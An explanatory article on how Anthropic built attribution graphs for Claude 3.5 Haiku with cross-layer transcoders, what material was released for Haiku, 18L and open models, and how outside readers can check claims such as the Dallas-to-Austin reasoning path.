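# Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and how outsiders can check them

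## What Anthropic published in 2025 and how an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to get from one prompt to one next word. Its nodes stand for pieces of the input, concepts active inside the model, and candidate outputs, and each edge has a number measuring the direct effect of one node on another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations.

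Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and evaluates it mostly on 18L, an unreleased 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. For example, they traced how Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for a rhyming word can become active before the model starts writing the line that ends with that word. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

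Haiku is a closed model, which means Anthropic has not released its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Anthropic put interactive versions of the Haiku graphs online but did not release the cross-layer transcoders, the auxiliary networks it used to make them.

Two months later, on 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a software library that makes attribution graphs for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. It also introduced a web interface on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship program, developed the library, and the organization Decode Research built the interface. The first examples used two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Users could generate graphs for their own prompts,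 annotate them, and change the value of a feature to see the effect on the output.

On 6 August, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that such interventions now also worked inside the Neuronpedia interface. In a joint review published the same day, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller groups reported that the library, which had started with a simpler kind of transcoder, now supported cross-layer transcoders. In November, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) formally described the library in *circuit-tracer*.

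Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 December 2025 and retired it on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page, so requests to the model on Anthropic's own platforms now fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates. Anthropic has committed to preserving the model's weights.

Outsiders have finished graphs for Haiku but can't inspect the model itself. For Gemma or Llama, they have the model, the transcoders and the program that combines them. How much this difference matters for checking a graph depends on what goes into it.

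### Inside a transformer

Claude, Gemma and Llama are all transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces one new token at a time. It first converts each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. From there on, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Write $r^{\ell}$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, $x^{\ell}$ for the stream as the second half of the layer receives it, and $y^{\ell}$ for what that second half adds. Then

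$$x^{\ell} = r^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(r^{\ell-1}), \qquad y^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad r^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}.$$

These equations leave out normalization, which rescales the stream before a layer uses it. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this additive flow of information and the modular structure of transformers among the properties that make transformers especially well suited to mechanistic analysis, because the additive flow lets a researcher split the computation into contributions from individual components.

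The attention half of each layer moves information between token positions. It contains several heads, and each head computes an attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The head then passes the vectors at those positions through a fixed matrix, called the OV matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. Computing the pattern is a nonlinear operation, but the rest of the head's computation is linear once the pattern is known, and the whole method depends on this linearity.

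An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes information within one token position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which gives the activations of the layer's neurons. It then multiplies these activations by another matrix and adds the result back to the stream.

An MLP layer is hard to explain neuron by neuron because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several concepts with no visible relation to each other. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore has to spread each concept across many of them. Hanna and colleagues add that neurons are seldom at zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is really firing.

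Some researchers think neurons can still be useful units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) repeats a case study from the Haiku work with plain neurons and obtains analogous results. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many of the units researchers now use in place of neurons are "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues also expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights. In their comparison, though, neurons scored clearly worse than transcoders on interpretability at a given level of accuracy, and they used transcoders for Haiku.

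### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It has many more units than the residual stream has dimensions (32 times as many is common, according to Hanna and colleagues), and its training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. These units are the features. Researchers work out what a feature responds to from its feature visualization, which shows text examples that activate the feature and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. If the examples all concern Texas, they label the feature "Texas", though these labels are human judgments and sometimes rough.

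A per-layer transcoder (PLT) does this for one layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the kind Anthropic trained for Haiku, covers all layers at once. Each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Reading comes first. At layer $\ell$ the CLT computes the activations of its features, $a^{\ell}$, from the residual stream:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right).$$

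Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ belongs to one feature. Multiplying that row by the stream, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU then sets the feature's activation equal to the pre-activation if the pre-activation exceeds a threshold, and to zero otherwise.

Then the features write. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$, written $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, collects the contributions of the features at layer $\ell$ and at every earlier layer:

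$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

A feature that reads at layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for its effect on each layer from 3 to the last. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers therefore has $L$ encoder matrices and $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 encoders and 153 decoders.

All those decoders make explanations shorter. Models often repeat or amplify the same information over several layers, and a PLT has to represent it again at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, the whole path collapsed into features at layer 1.

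Training minimizes the sum of two terms. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real and the reconstructed MLP outputs, summed over layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2 .$$

On its own this term would reward the CLT for using as many features as it liked. The sparsity penalty works against that:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left( c \cdot \left\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell} \right).$$

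Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined into one, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds about as much to the penalty as a very strongly active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. Each activation is multiplied by the size of its feature's decoder because training could otherwise make the penalty almost zero by shrinking every activation and enlarging every decoder to compensate.

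The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features in total and was trained on activations from roughly 16 billion tokens of pretraining and finetuning data.

### From a replacement model to a local one

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers replaced by a trained CLT's reconstructions. Its attention layers run as usual. If the replacement model behaved just like the original, an explanation of it would also explain much of the original, in terms of features that people can understand.

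The replacement model doesn't behave just like the original. With the largest CLT for 18L, its most likely next token matched 18L's on half of a set of test prompts. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next, and the CLT then has to process inputs unlike those it was trained on, which came only from the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* explicitly distinguishes between reconstructing each layer well and replacing the whole model well.

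So Anthropic's researchers gave up some generality and built a local replacement model, which holds for a single prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, spell out the construction for per-layer transcoders, and it goes the same way for a CLT. First run the original model on the prompt, recording every MLP output, every attention pattern and every number by which normalization divides the stream. Next compute the features and their reconstructions, and subtract these from the recorded MLP outputs. What remains at each layer and token position is the reconstruction error,

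$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}.$$

Anthropic then replaces the MLP layers with the features and adds the error $e^{\ell}$ back as a constant. The reconstruction plus the error equals the true output, so every later layer receives exactly what it received in the original run. Anthropic also freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

Freezing makes the arithmetic tractable. A transformer has three sources of nonlinearity: the computation of attention patterns, the division in normalization, and the MLP layers. Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators turns them into fixed multipliers. Features replace the MLP layers, and each feature adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The direct effect of one feature on a later one therefore involves only multiplication by constants and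 addition, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to the later feature's pre-activation. The only remaining nonlinearity is the JumpReLU threshold at each feature.

Because the local model takes as given which positions each head draws on, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph has strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any influence on the output. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the method cannot trace.

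### Nodes, edges and the sum at each feature

An attribution graph depicts the local replacement model at work on its prompt. It has four types of node:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt;
- a feature node for each active feature at each token position;
- an error node for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, one at every layer and token position, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) specifies;
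- an output node for each candidate next token, standing for its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

Edges run from embeddings, features and error nodes to features and outputs. No edge leads into an error node. The error is a recorded constant, and the graph doesn't show where it came from or what its contents mean.

The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

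$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how much the pre-activation of $t$ rises for each unit of activation in $s$, counting only direct effects. No weight of that description exists as a stored number in the original model, hence "virtual". One computes it from the source's decoder vectors, the target's encoder vector and the frozen machinery between them:

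$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left( W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The sum runs over the layers at which $s$ writes before $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ maps a vector from layer $\ell$ at the source's token position $c_s$ to layer $\ell_t$ at the target's position $c_t$, adding up the routes between them. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through an attention head multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix. $J$ excludes routes through other features because they appear in the graph as paths of several edges.

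A program computes the edges without enumerating the routes. It starts at the target, inserts the target's encoder vector as a gradient, and runs one backward pass through the model with all nonlinear parts held constant. That pass gives the edges from every possible source, and the program repeats it for each target node.

The core of this calculation predates Anthropic's papers. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) computed the effect of one per-layer transcoder feature on another by multiplying the source feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and the target feature's encoder vector. They also extended the calculation through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues credit them with essentially the same logic. The additions by Ameisen and colleagues include cross-layer features, error nodes and a more global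 pruning method.

A useful consequence of the linear setup is that the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. To see why, recall that the pre-activation is the product of the target's encoder vector with the stream at that point, and that the stream is a sum of everything that earlier nodes wrote. The product with a sum is the sum of the products. Each embedding, each feature and each error vector therefore accounts for its own share, that share is its edge, and nothing is left over:

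$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ counts as 1 for embeddings and error nodes. (The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* omits $a_s$, but the sum only works with it.) The transcoders that Hanna and colleagues describe also have bias terms, fixed numbers that the Anthropic formulas leave out. A bias in the encoder adds a constant to the total and changes nothing else in the argument.

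### A small case in numbers

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the prompt is one token long, attention adds nothing, and the normalization denominators are all 1. The target $t$ is a feature at layer 3 with encoder vector (1, 2) and a JumpReLU threshold of 2. Before layer 3, four nodes have written to the stream: the token's embedding, a layer-1 feature $s$ with activation 5, a layer-2 feature $u$ with activation 2, and the error at layer 2. There is no error at layer 1 because the reconstruction there is perfect.

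| Source node | What it wrote before layer 3 | Virtual weight to *t* | Edge to *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (0.2, 0.4) | – | 1.0 |
| Feature *s*, activation 5 | 5 × (0.3, 0) at layer 1 and 5 × (0.1, 0.1) at layer 2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Feature *u*, activation 2 | 2 × (0.4, −0.4) at layer 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Error at layer 2 | (−0.1, 0.2) | – | 0.3 |
| **Total** | (2.9, 0.3) | | **3.5** |

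In the row for $s$, the layer-1 decoder vector is (0.3, 0), and its dot product with the encoder vector is 0.3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.3. The layer-2 decoder vector (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. The virtual weight is the sum, 0.6, and the edge is 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. What $s$ writes to layer 3 does not affect the edge, because $t$ has already read the stream by then.

The four edges add up to 3.5. Calculating directly from the stream at layer 3, which is (2.9, 0.3), gives the same result, since its dot product with (1, 2) is 2.9 + 0.6 = 3.5. That exceeds the threshold, so $t$ is active with activation 3.5.

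If $s$ were at an earlier token and its output reached $t$ only through one attention head, with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV matrix that leaves vectors unchanged, the virtual weight would be 0.3 and the edge 1.5. On another prompt, the same head might have an attention weight of 0.1, which would make the virtual weight smaller. The part of a virtual weight that runs through attention changes with the attention pattern, while the part that runs through the residual stream alone is the same on every prompt, apart from normalization.

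Edges divide up a feature's pre-activation. Because of the threshold, you can't tell from an edge alone how much the feature's activation would change if the source were removed. Without $s$, and with everything else unchanged, the pre-activation of $t$ would be 0.5. This is below the threshold, so $t$ would switch off and its activation would fall by 3.5, even though the edge from $s$ is only 3.0.

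### From the full graph to a readable diagram

Real graphs are much larger than this one. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Anthropic's researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, then group the remaining nodes by hand into supernodes, sets that they judge to play the same role on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one because the completion depends only on the word beginning with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

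For the Haiku prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified diagram has a "Dallas" supernode that promotes "Texas" and a "capital" supernode that promotes "say a capital". Both paths lead to "say Austin", and another path runs there directly from "Dallas". Such a diagram reflects the researchers' decisions about which nodes to keep, what to call them and which to group into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that met all their needs. They leave it to readers to verify that the groupings make sense.

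### Why a graph is a hypothesis

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original, because it adds back whatever error the transcoder leaves at each layer. This match would hold for any transcoder, good or bad, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. If none of a transcoder's features ever activated, its reconstructions would be zero and the error at each layer would equal the entire MLP output. The local model would still match the original, but its graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs, and would explain almost nothing. A good transcoder leaves smaller errors, so its features account for more of the MLP output.

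Even when its errors are small, the local replacement model can reach the same output as the original model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which the two models work by the same steps "mechanistic faithfulness." They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it further away. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this back-and-forth because the CLT combines it into features that write to many layers at once. If the original model does work by mutual reinforcement, the CLT graph has the right output but the wrong mechanism.

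The differences appear when something changes. If we remove feature $s$ from the original model in the numerical example by subtracting what it wrote, the layer-2 MLP receives a different input and computes a new output. The graph holds the layer-2 error fixed at (−0.1, 0.2), but that value was calculated for the old input and may be different for the new one. According to the edges, $t$ should switch off, but we have to run the original model to find out whether it does.

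For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs as hypotheses about Haiku and test them with interventions, in which they change a feature's activation in the original model and measure the effects downstream. For example, when they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. Running such a test requires the model's weights to carry out the altered computation and the transcoder's vectors to know what to alter. Anyone can download both for Gemma-2-2b, but Anthropic has released neither for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

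## What was released and what was withheld for each model

Outsiders can't run either Haiku or 18L, but the public material for 18L is more detailed. The table compares both with the first two open models that the circuit-tracer library supported. "Private" means only Anthropic has the item.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18L | Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Private | Private | Public |
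| Transcoder weights | Private | Private | Public: per-layer and cross-layer sets for both models |
| Graph files | Public, for prompts that Anthropic chose | Public, for chosen prompts and a small random sample | Public examples, plus any graph a user makes |
| Feature visualizations | Public, for features in the graphs and a random sample | Public, for features in the graphs and a random sample | Public |
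| Layer positions | Not visible in the Haiku paper's graphs; only "first", "mid" or "final" for sample features | Visible | Visible |
| Error nodes | One per token | One per layer and token | One per layer and token |
| Making new graphs | Anthropic only | Anthropic only | Anyone |
| Intervening | Anthropic only | Anthropic only | Anyone |
| Training recipe | General guidance, with feature and token counts | General guidance, with feature and token counts | Compute estimates for Gemma; a public training library |
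| Interface code | Public, in a simplified version | Public, in a simplified version | Public, as part of circuit-tracer |

The public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for the open models differ from Haiku's in activation function as well as size. Hanna and colleagues used ReLU, which lets every positive value through, while Anthropic used JumpReLU, which lets through only values above a threshold. The Gemma CLT in their Dallas case study has 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku's. *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, by Hanna and Piotrowski, lets visitors to Neuronpedia browse Gemma features one at a time.

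For 18L, Ameisen and colleagues published graphs for a random sample of their evaluation prompts, including a patent text that breaks off after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" (the next word is "coupled"). Each prompt has two graphs, one from a CLT and one from per-layer transcoders, so readers can see how much the graph depends on the kind of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues also published an interactive page with the virtual weights between 2,931 features that 18L uses for two-digit addition. Most of the public Haiku graphs are from the case studies of Lindsey and colleagues, and a few more are in the methods paper. Kauvar later studied another Haiku graph in *Circuit Vignette*, for a prompt in which the model is told it is a preschool student.

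### How the Haiku graphs differ from the 18L graphs

Lindsey and colleagues changed the pruning and display of the graphs in their paper. A node's height shows its layer in an 18L graph, but in their Haiku graphs it shows the length of the longest path from the prompt's tokens to that node. Edges still always point upward, but two features at the same height may belong to layers that are far apart.

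This makes it hard to check claims about depth. For example, Lindsey and colleagues observe that in many of their pruned graphs the final token has nodes in all layers, while earlier tokens have nodes only in the early ones. They infer that the model often fetches information from earlier tokens first and then does most of the relevant computation at the final token. A reader can't see this pattern in the Haiku pictures, because height no longer represents layer. For 18L, by contrast, anyone can open the graph for the acronym example and check that the features "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" are in layer 13 and beyond, as Ameisen and colleagues report. Readers also need to know the layers to judge the published interventions, since some effects follow automatically from the layers at which the researchers intervened.

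Lindsey and colleagues also merged the error nodes of all layers into one node per token. The reader can still see at which tokens the transcoder failed, but not at which layers. Merging can also make the error look smaller than it is. Suppose the error at layer 3 adds 2.0 to a feature's pre-activation and the error at layer 9 subtracts 1.5. If the merged edge is their sum, its weight is only 0.5, although the feature depends heavily on two errors that nobody can interpret.

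The third change was an extra round of pruning. The researchers tagged some nodes of interest, then pruned further while keeping the tagged nodes. They did this to make the graphs easier to explore, which is reasonable, but it weakens two inferences a reader might draw. A node's presence no longer shows that it has a lot of influence, since it may have been kept because it was tagged. And if a graph shows no alternative to the path the researchers describe, the extra pruning may have removed one. For one 18L prompt, by contrast, Ameisen and colleagues published the same graph at four pruning levels, with 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes, so readers can see what further pruning removes.

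Outside the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues show 50 randomly sampled features from each model. They label the 18L samples as layer 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17, and the Haiku samples only as first layer, mid-layer or final layer. The random samples give a fairer impression of typical features than the case studies do. But because the Haiku labels give only three depths, and "mid-layer" is vague, readers can't trace how Haiku's features change from layer to layer or work out how many layers it has.

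### Where the example texts come from

For both of Anthropic's models, the feature visualizations show snippets from public datasets: Common Corpus, the Pile without its books, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a collection of conversations between humans and assistants. Some snippets are those that activate the feature most strongly, and others cover the range from that maximum down to zero. Because the datasets are public, readers can look up the text surrounding a snippet. But the snippets may represent some Haiku features poorly, because Anthropic trained Haiku's CLT partly on finetuning data. A feature that responds mainly to such data might be hard to interpret from public text.

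A reader can check whether a label fits the snippets, but finding out whether the feature responds to other texts requires the model and the CLT. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled arithmetic features from snippets alone, they thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Those sums always end in 5, but so do others, such as 7 + 8. For addition, they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the paper includes such plots. Fuzzier concepts have no complete set of prompts to run, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labeling errors to be worse there.

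### What Anthropic shared for replication

To help others repeat their work, Ameisen and colleagues shared details of the pruning method, guidance on training a CLT, and code for the graph interface.

The pruning method comes with pseudocode. It starts by replacing every edge weight with its absolute value and dividing by the total of all edges into the same target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$. Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and adding up all paths of every length gives

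$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The influence of node $s$ on the output is then

$$\mathrm{influence}(s) = \sum_{t} p_t\, B_{ts},$$

where $t$ runs over the output nodes and $p_t$ is the probability of each output token. The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges between them in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. With these settings the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

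The pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the output probabilities in the wrong order. This gives the influence of the outputs on the other nodes, which is always zero because no edges leave an output node. The paper's main text describes the calculation correctly and matches the formula above.

Ameisen and colleagues give both machine learning and engineering guidance for training CLTs. They advise shuffling the training data token by token, because results were significantly worse without it. They increased the sparsity penalty for larger Haiku CLTs to keep the number of active features from growing with size, and aimed for active features in the low hundreds per token. In their setup, a CLT needs no more computation per chip than a set of per-layer transcoders, but it needs more network bandwidth, by a factor equal to the number of layers.

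They estimate the computing time needed to train CLTs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which is within reach of a university group. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours. In August 2025, Lin also announced a CLT training library from the research group EleutherAI, designed for people with few GPUs. Outsiders still cannot train a new CLT for Haiku, because training requires the model's activations at every layer, which they cannot access.

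The interface code is on GitHub under the MIT license, which allows almost any reuse. It is a simplified version of the interface Anthropic's researchers use. They removed several analysis tools and suggest that other practitioners may want to rebuild them. The internal version arranges such tools in a grid and can show dozens to thousands of features. The public version is meant for inspecting graphs that someone has already labeled. Hanna and colleagues built it into circuit-tracer.

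### What a graph file contains

Each interactive graph has an underlying file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* specifies the fields of such a file. Lin (2025) says in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia based this specification on Anthropic's original data formats.

| Part of the file | Required fields | Optional fields |
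|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | short name, model, prompt, prompt split into tokens | location of the feature visualizations, transcoders and program used, settings for generation and pruning |
| `nodes` | two identifiers, feature number, layer, token position, node type, label | influence, activation |
| `links` | source node, target node, weight | none |
| `qParams` | none | pinned nodes, supernodes, other details of the saved view |

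Each feature also has its own file, which contains the feature's number and example texts. The examples are grouped by how strongly they activate the feature, and each token has an activation value. The file may also list the output tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses.

Hanna and colleagues link to a Gemma graph for the Dallas prompt. In that graph, the node identifier `21_5943_10` stands for feature 5943 in layer 21 at token position 10, the word "is".

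The format has no fields for encoder or decoder vectors, JumpReLU thresholds, attention patterns or the contents of error nodes. Each link has a single weight that combines every route from the source to the target, so the file doesn't show how much of the effect passed through attention or which heads carried it. Readers can add and compare the weights but can't recalculate them.

The file may contain information that the picture hides, most importantly each node's layer. The specification requires a layer value for every node, so changing a node's height on the page does not in itself remove its layer from the data. However, the field accepts any number or text, so the value need not be the true layer. One test is to compare the values for the same feature in several Haiku graphs. A CLT feature reads at one fixed layer, so a true layer value would be the same in every graph, while the longest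 path to the feature changes from prompt to prompt.

A reader can check whether a file merges the errors from different layers by counting the "mlp reconstruction error" nodes at each token position. If there is only one, the errors were merged and can't be separated by layer again. Pruned nodes are also missing, since Anthropic's pseudocode builds a new graph from the nodes it keeps. The public algorithm can prune a Haiku graph further, but it can't restore the pruned nodes or the separate errors.

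A Haiku file may well lack influence and activation values, because Neuronpedia marks both as optional and traces them to circuit-tracer, which came out two months after the Haiku graphs. Activation would be particularly useful, because the difference between a feature's activation and the sum of its remaining edges would show how much of the feature's input the pruning removed.

### Haiku and Gemma graphs side by side

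Neuronpedia has featured Anthropic's Haiku graphs since June 2025, in the same menus as graphs for Gemma-2-2b. Visitors can type a new prompt for Gemma and get a graph within seconds, and Lin reported that users had already made almost 5,000. For Haiku, visitors can only choose from graphs Anthropic made. The site also accepts uploads for other models, but its validator checks that a file has the right fields, not that its numbers are correct.

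The shared viewer makes the two kinds of graph look more comparable than they are. The Gemma graphs that Neuronpedia offered at first used per-layer transcoders. In one comparison on 18L, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. So a Gemma graph with more steps than a Haiku graph for the same prompt doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma takes more steps.

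Anthropic's researchers sometimes started from automatic feature labels but found human ones more reliable, whereas Neuronpedia's default labels for Gemma come from a language model. For feature 5943 in layer 21, an older automatic method gave a label that mixed locations, political words and code. Lin's newer method, which also uses the output tokens that a feature promotes, labels it "cities". In the Dallas graph, the same feature belongs to a supernode called "capital cities / say a capital city", a narrower description that suits its role on that prompt.

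## Checking a Haiku claim with the public graph and the model's outputs

A reader with the public Haiku material can check whether Anthropic's researchers described a graph correctly, but not whether Haiku works as they describe. Simplifying a full graph into a paper's diagram can introduce many mistakes, and readers can look for most of them. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a good practice case because it is short and has one right answer.

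### Stating the claim

Lindsey and colleagues conclude from this prompt that the replacement model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". They also conclude that Haiku itself reasons in these two steps, alongside a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The public graph can confirm or refute only the conclusion about the replacement model.

The claim should be specific enough to turn out wrong. "Haiku thinks of Texas" is too vague, since a Texas feature could be active without affecting the answer. A more useful version has four parts, and the graph has something to say about each:

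1. Some features active on this prompt respond to Texas in general and not only to Dallas.
2. Those features get much of their input from the "Dallas" token.
3. They raise the score of "Austin", either directly or through "say Austin" features.
4. The path through them accounts for a substantial part of the influence that "Dallas" has on the output.

The claim also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning they are evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but don't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. The Dallas claim could still be true even if a graph for another city had no state features.

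### Reading the examples before the labels

The interactive graph is next to the case study in the paper and also on Neuronpedia. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues, so it makes sense to start from the "Austin" output and work backward. Clicking a node brings up its feature visualization. A beginner will need longer than a trained reader, who can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

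Lindsey and colleagues describe the labels in the graph as very rough. Relying on them can also make reasoning circular, because when Ameisen and colleagues label an abstract feature, they may look at the features it connects to as well as the texts that activate it. If a researcher labels a feature "Texas" partly because it sits between "Dallas" and "Austin", the label isn't independent evidence that the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" runs through Texas.

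The remedy is to read the example texts and write down a label before looking at the published one. Neuronpedia's file format stores the published label in a field called `clerp`, so a reader who has the file can blank out all the labels before starting.

For the "Texas" features, the examples should include texts about Texas that don't mention Dallas. If every example were about Dallas, the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" would be the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" with an extra node. Lindsey and colleagues point out that one of the Texas features in this graph responds to law and government in Texas. The short label leaves out this detail, but that doesn't weaken the claim, because only the Texas part of the feature's meaning matters on this prompt.

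For features near the output, the token that comes next is usually what matters, and the activating text can be misleading. In Lin's example from Gemma, an older automatic method labeled one feature "citation numbers". But the next token in the examples was always "8", and a newer method that looks at the next token labeled the feature "say 8".

Looking at the next token can also mislead. It led Ameisen and colleagues to mistake Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature for one about any sum ending in 5. One of the feature's example texts is a list of scientific references that includes "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The feature helps to predict the year, which is the volume number, 36, plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Another text is a table of astronomical measurements in which an observation starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicts that it will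 end at minute 45. Hardly anyone would spot the addition in either text without already suspecting it.

The mistake changes the explanation of the circuit. If the feature meant "the sum ends in 5", Haiku would already have worked out the last digit at that point. A "_6 + _9" feature is an earlier step, which looks up the digit and passes it to features for the sum.

A reader without the model can't test the feature on every two-digit sum, as Ameisen and colleagues did, but can look through the examples for a counterexample, such as a text where the feature is active and the 5 comes from 7 + 8. If dozens of examples include no counterexample, the narrower label is more likely, but not certain. Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish features that respond to only a few inputs from features that only seem to because those inputs are common in the dataset. For example, a general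 Texas feature might look like a Texas law feature if the dataset contains a lot of Texas law.

### Checking the supernodes

A supernode should contain features that do the same job on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues generally want its members to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction, which readers can check from the edges. If most "Texas" features have positive edges to "say Austin" and one has a negative edge, that one probably belongs elsewhere.

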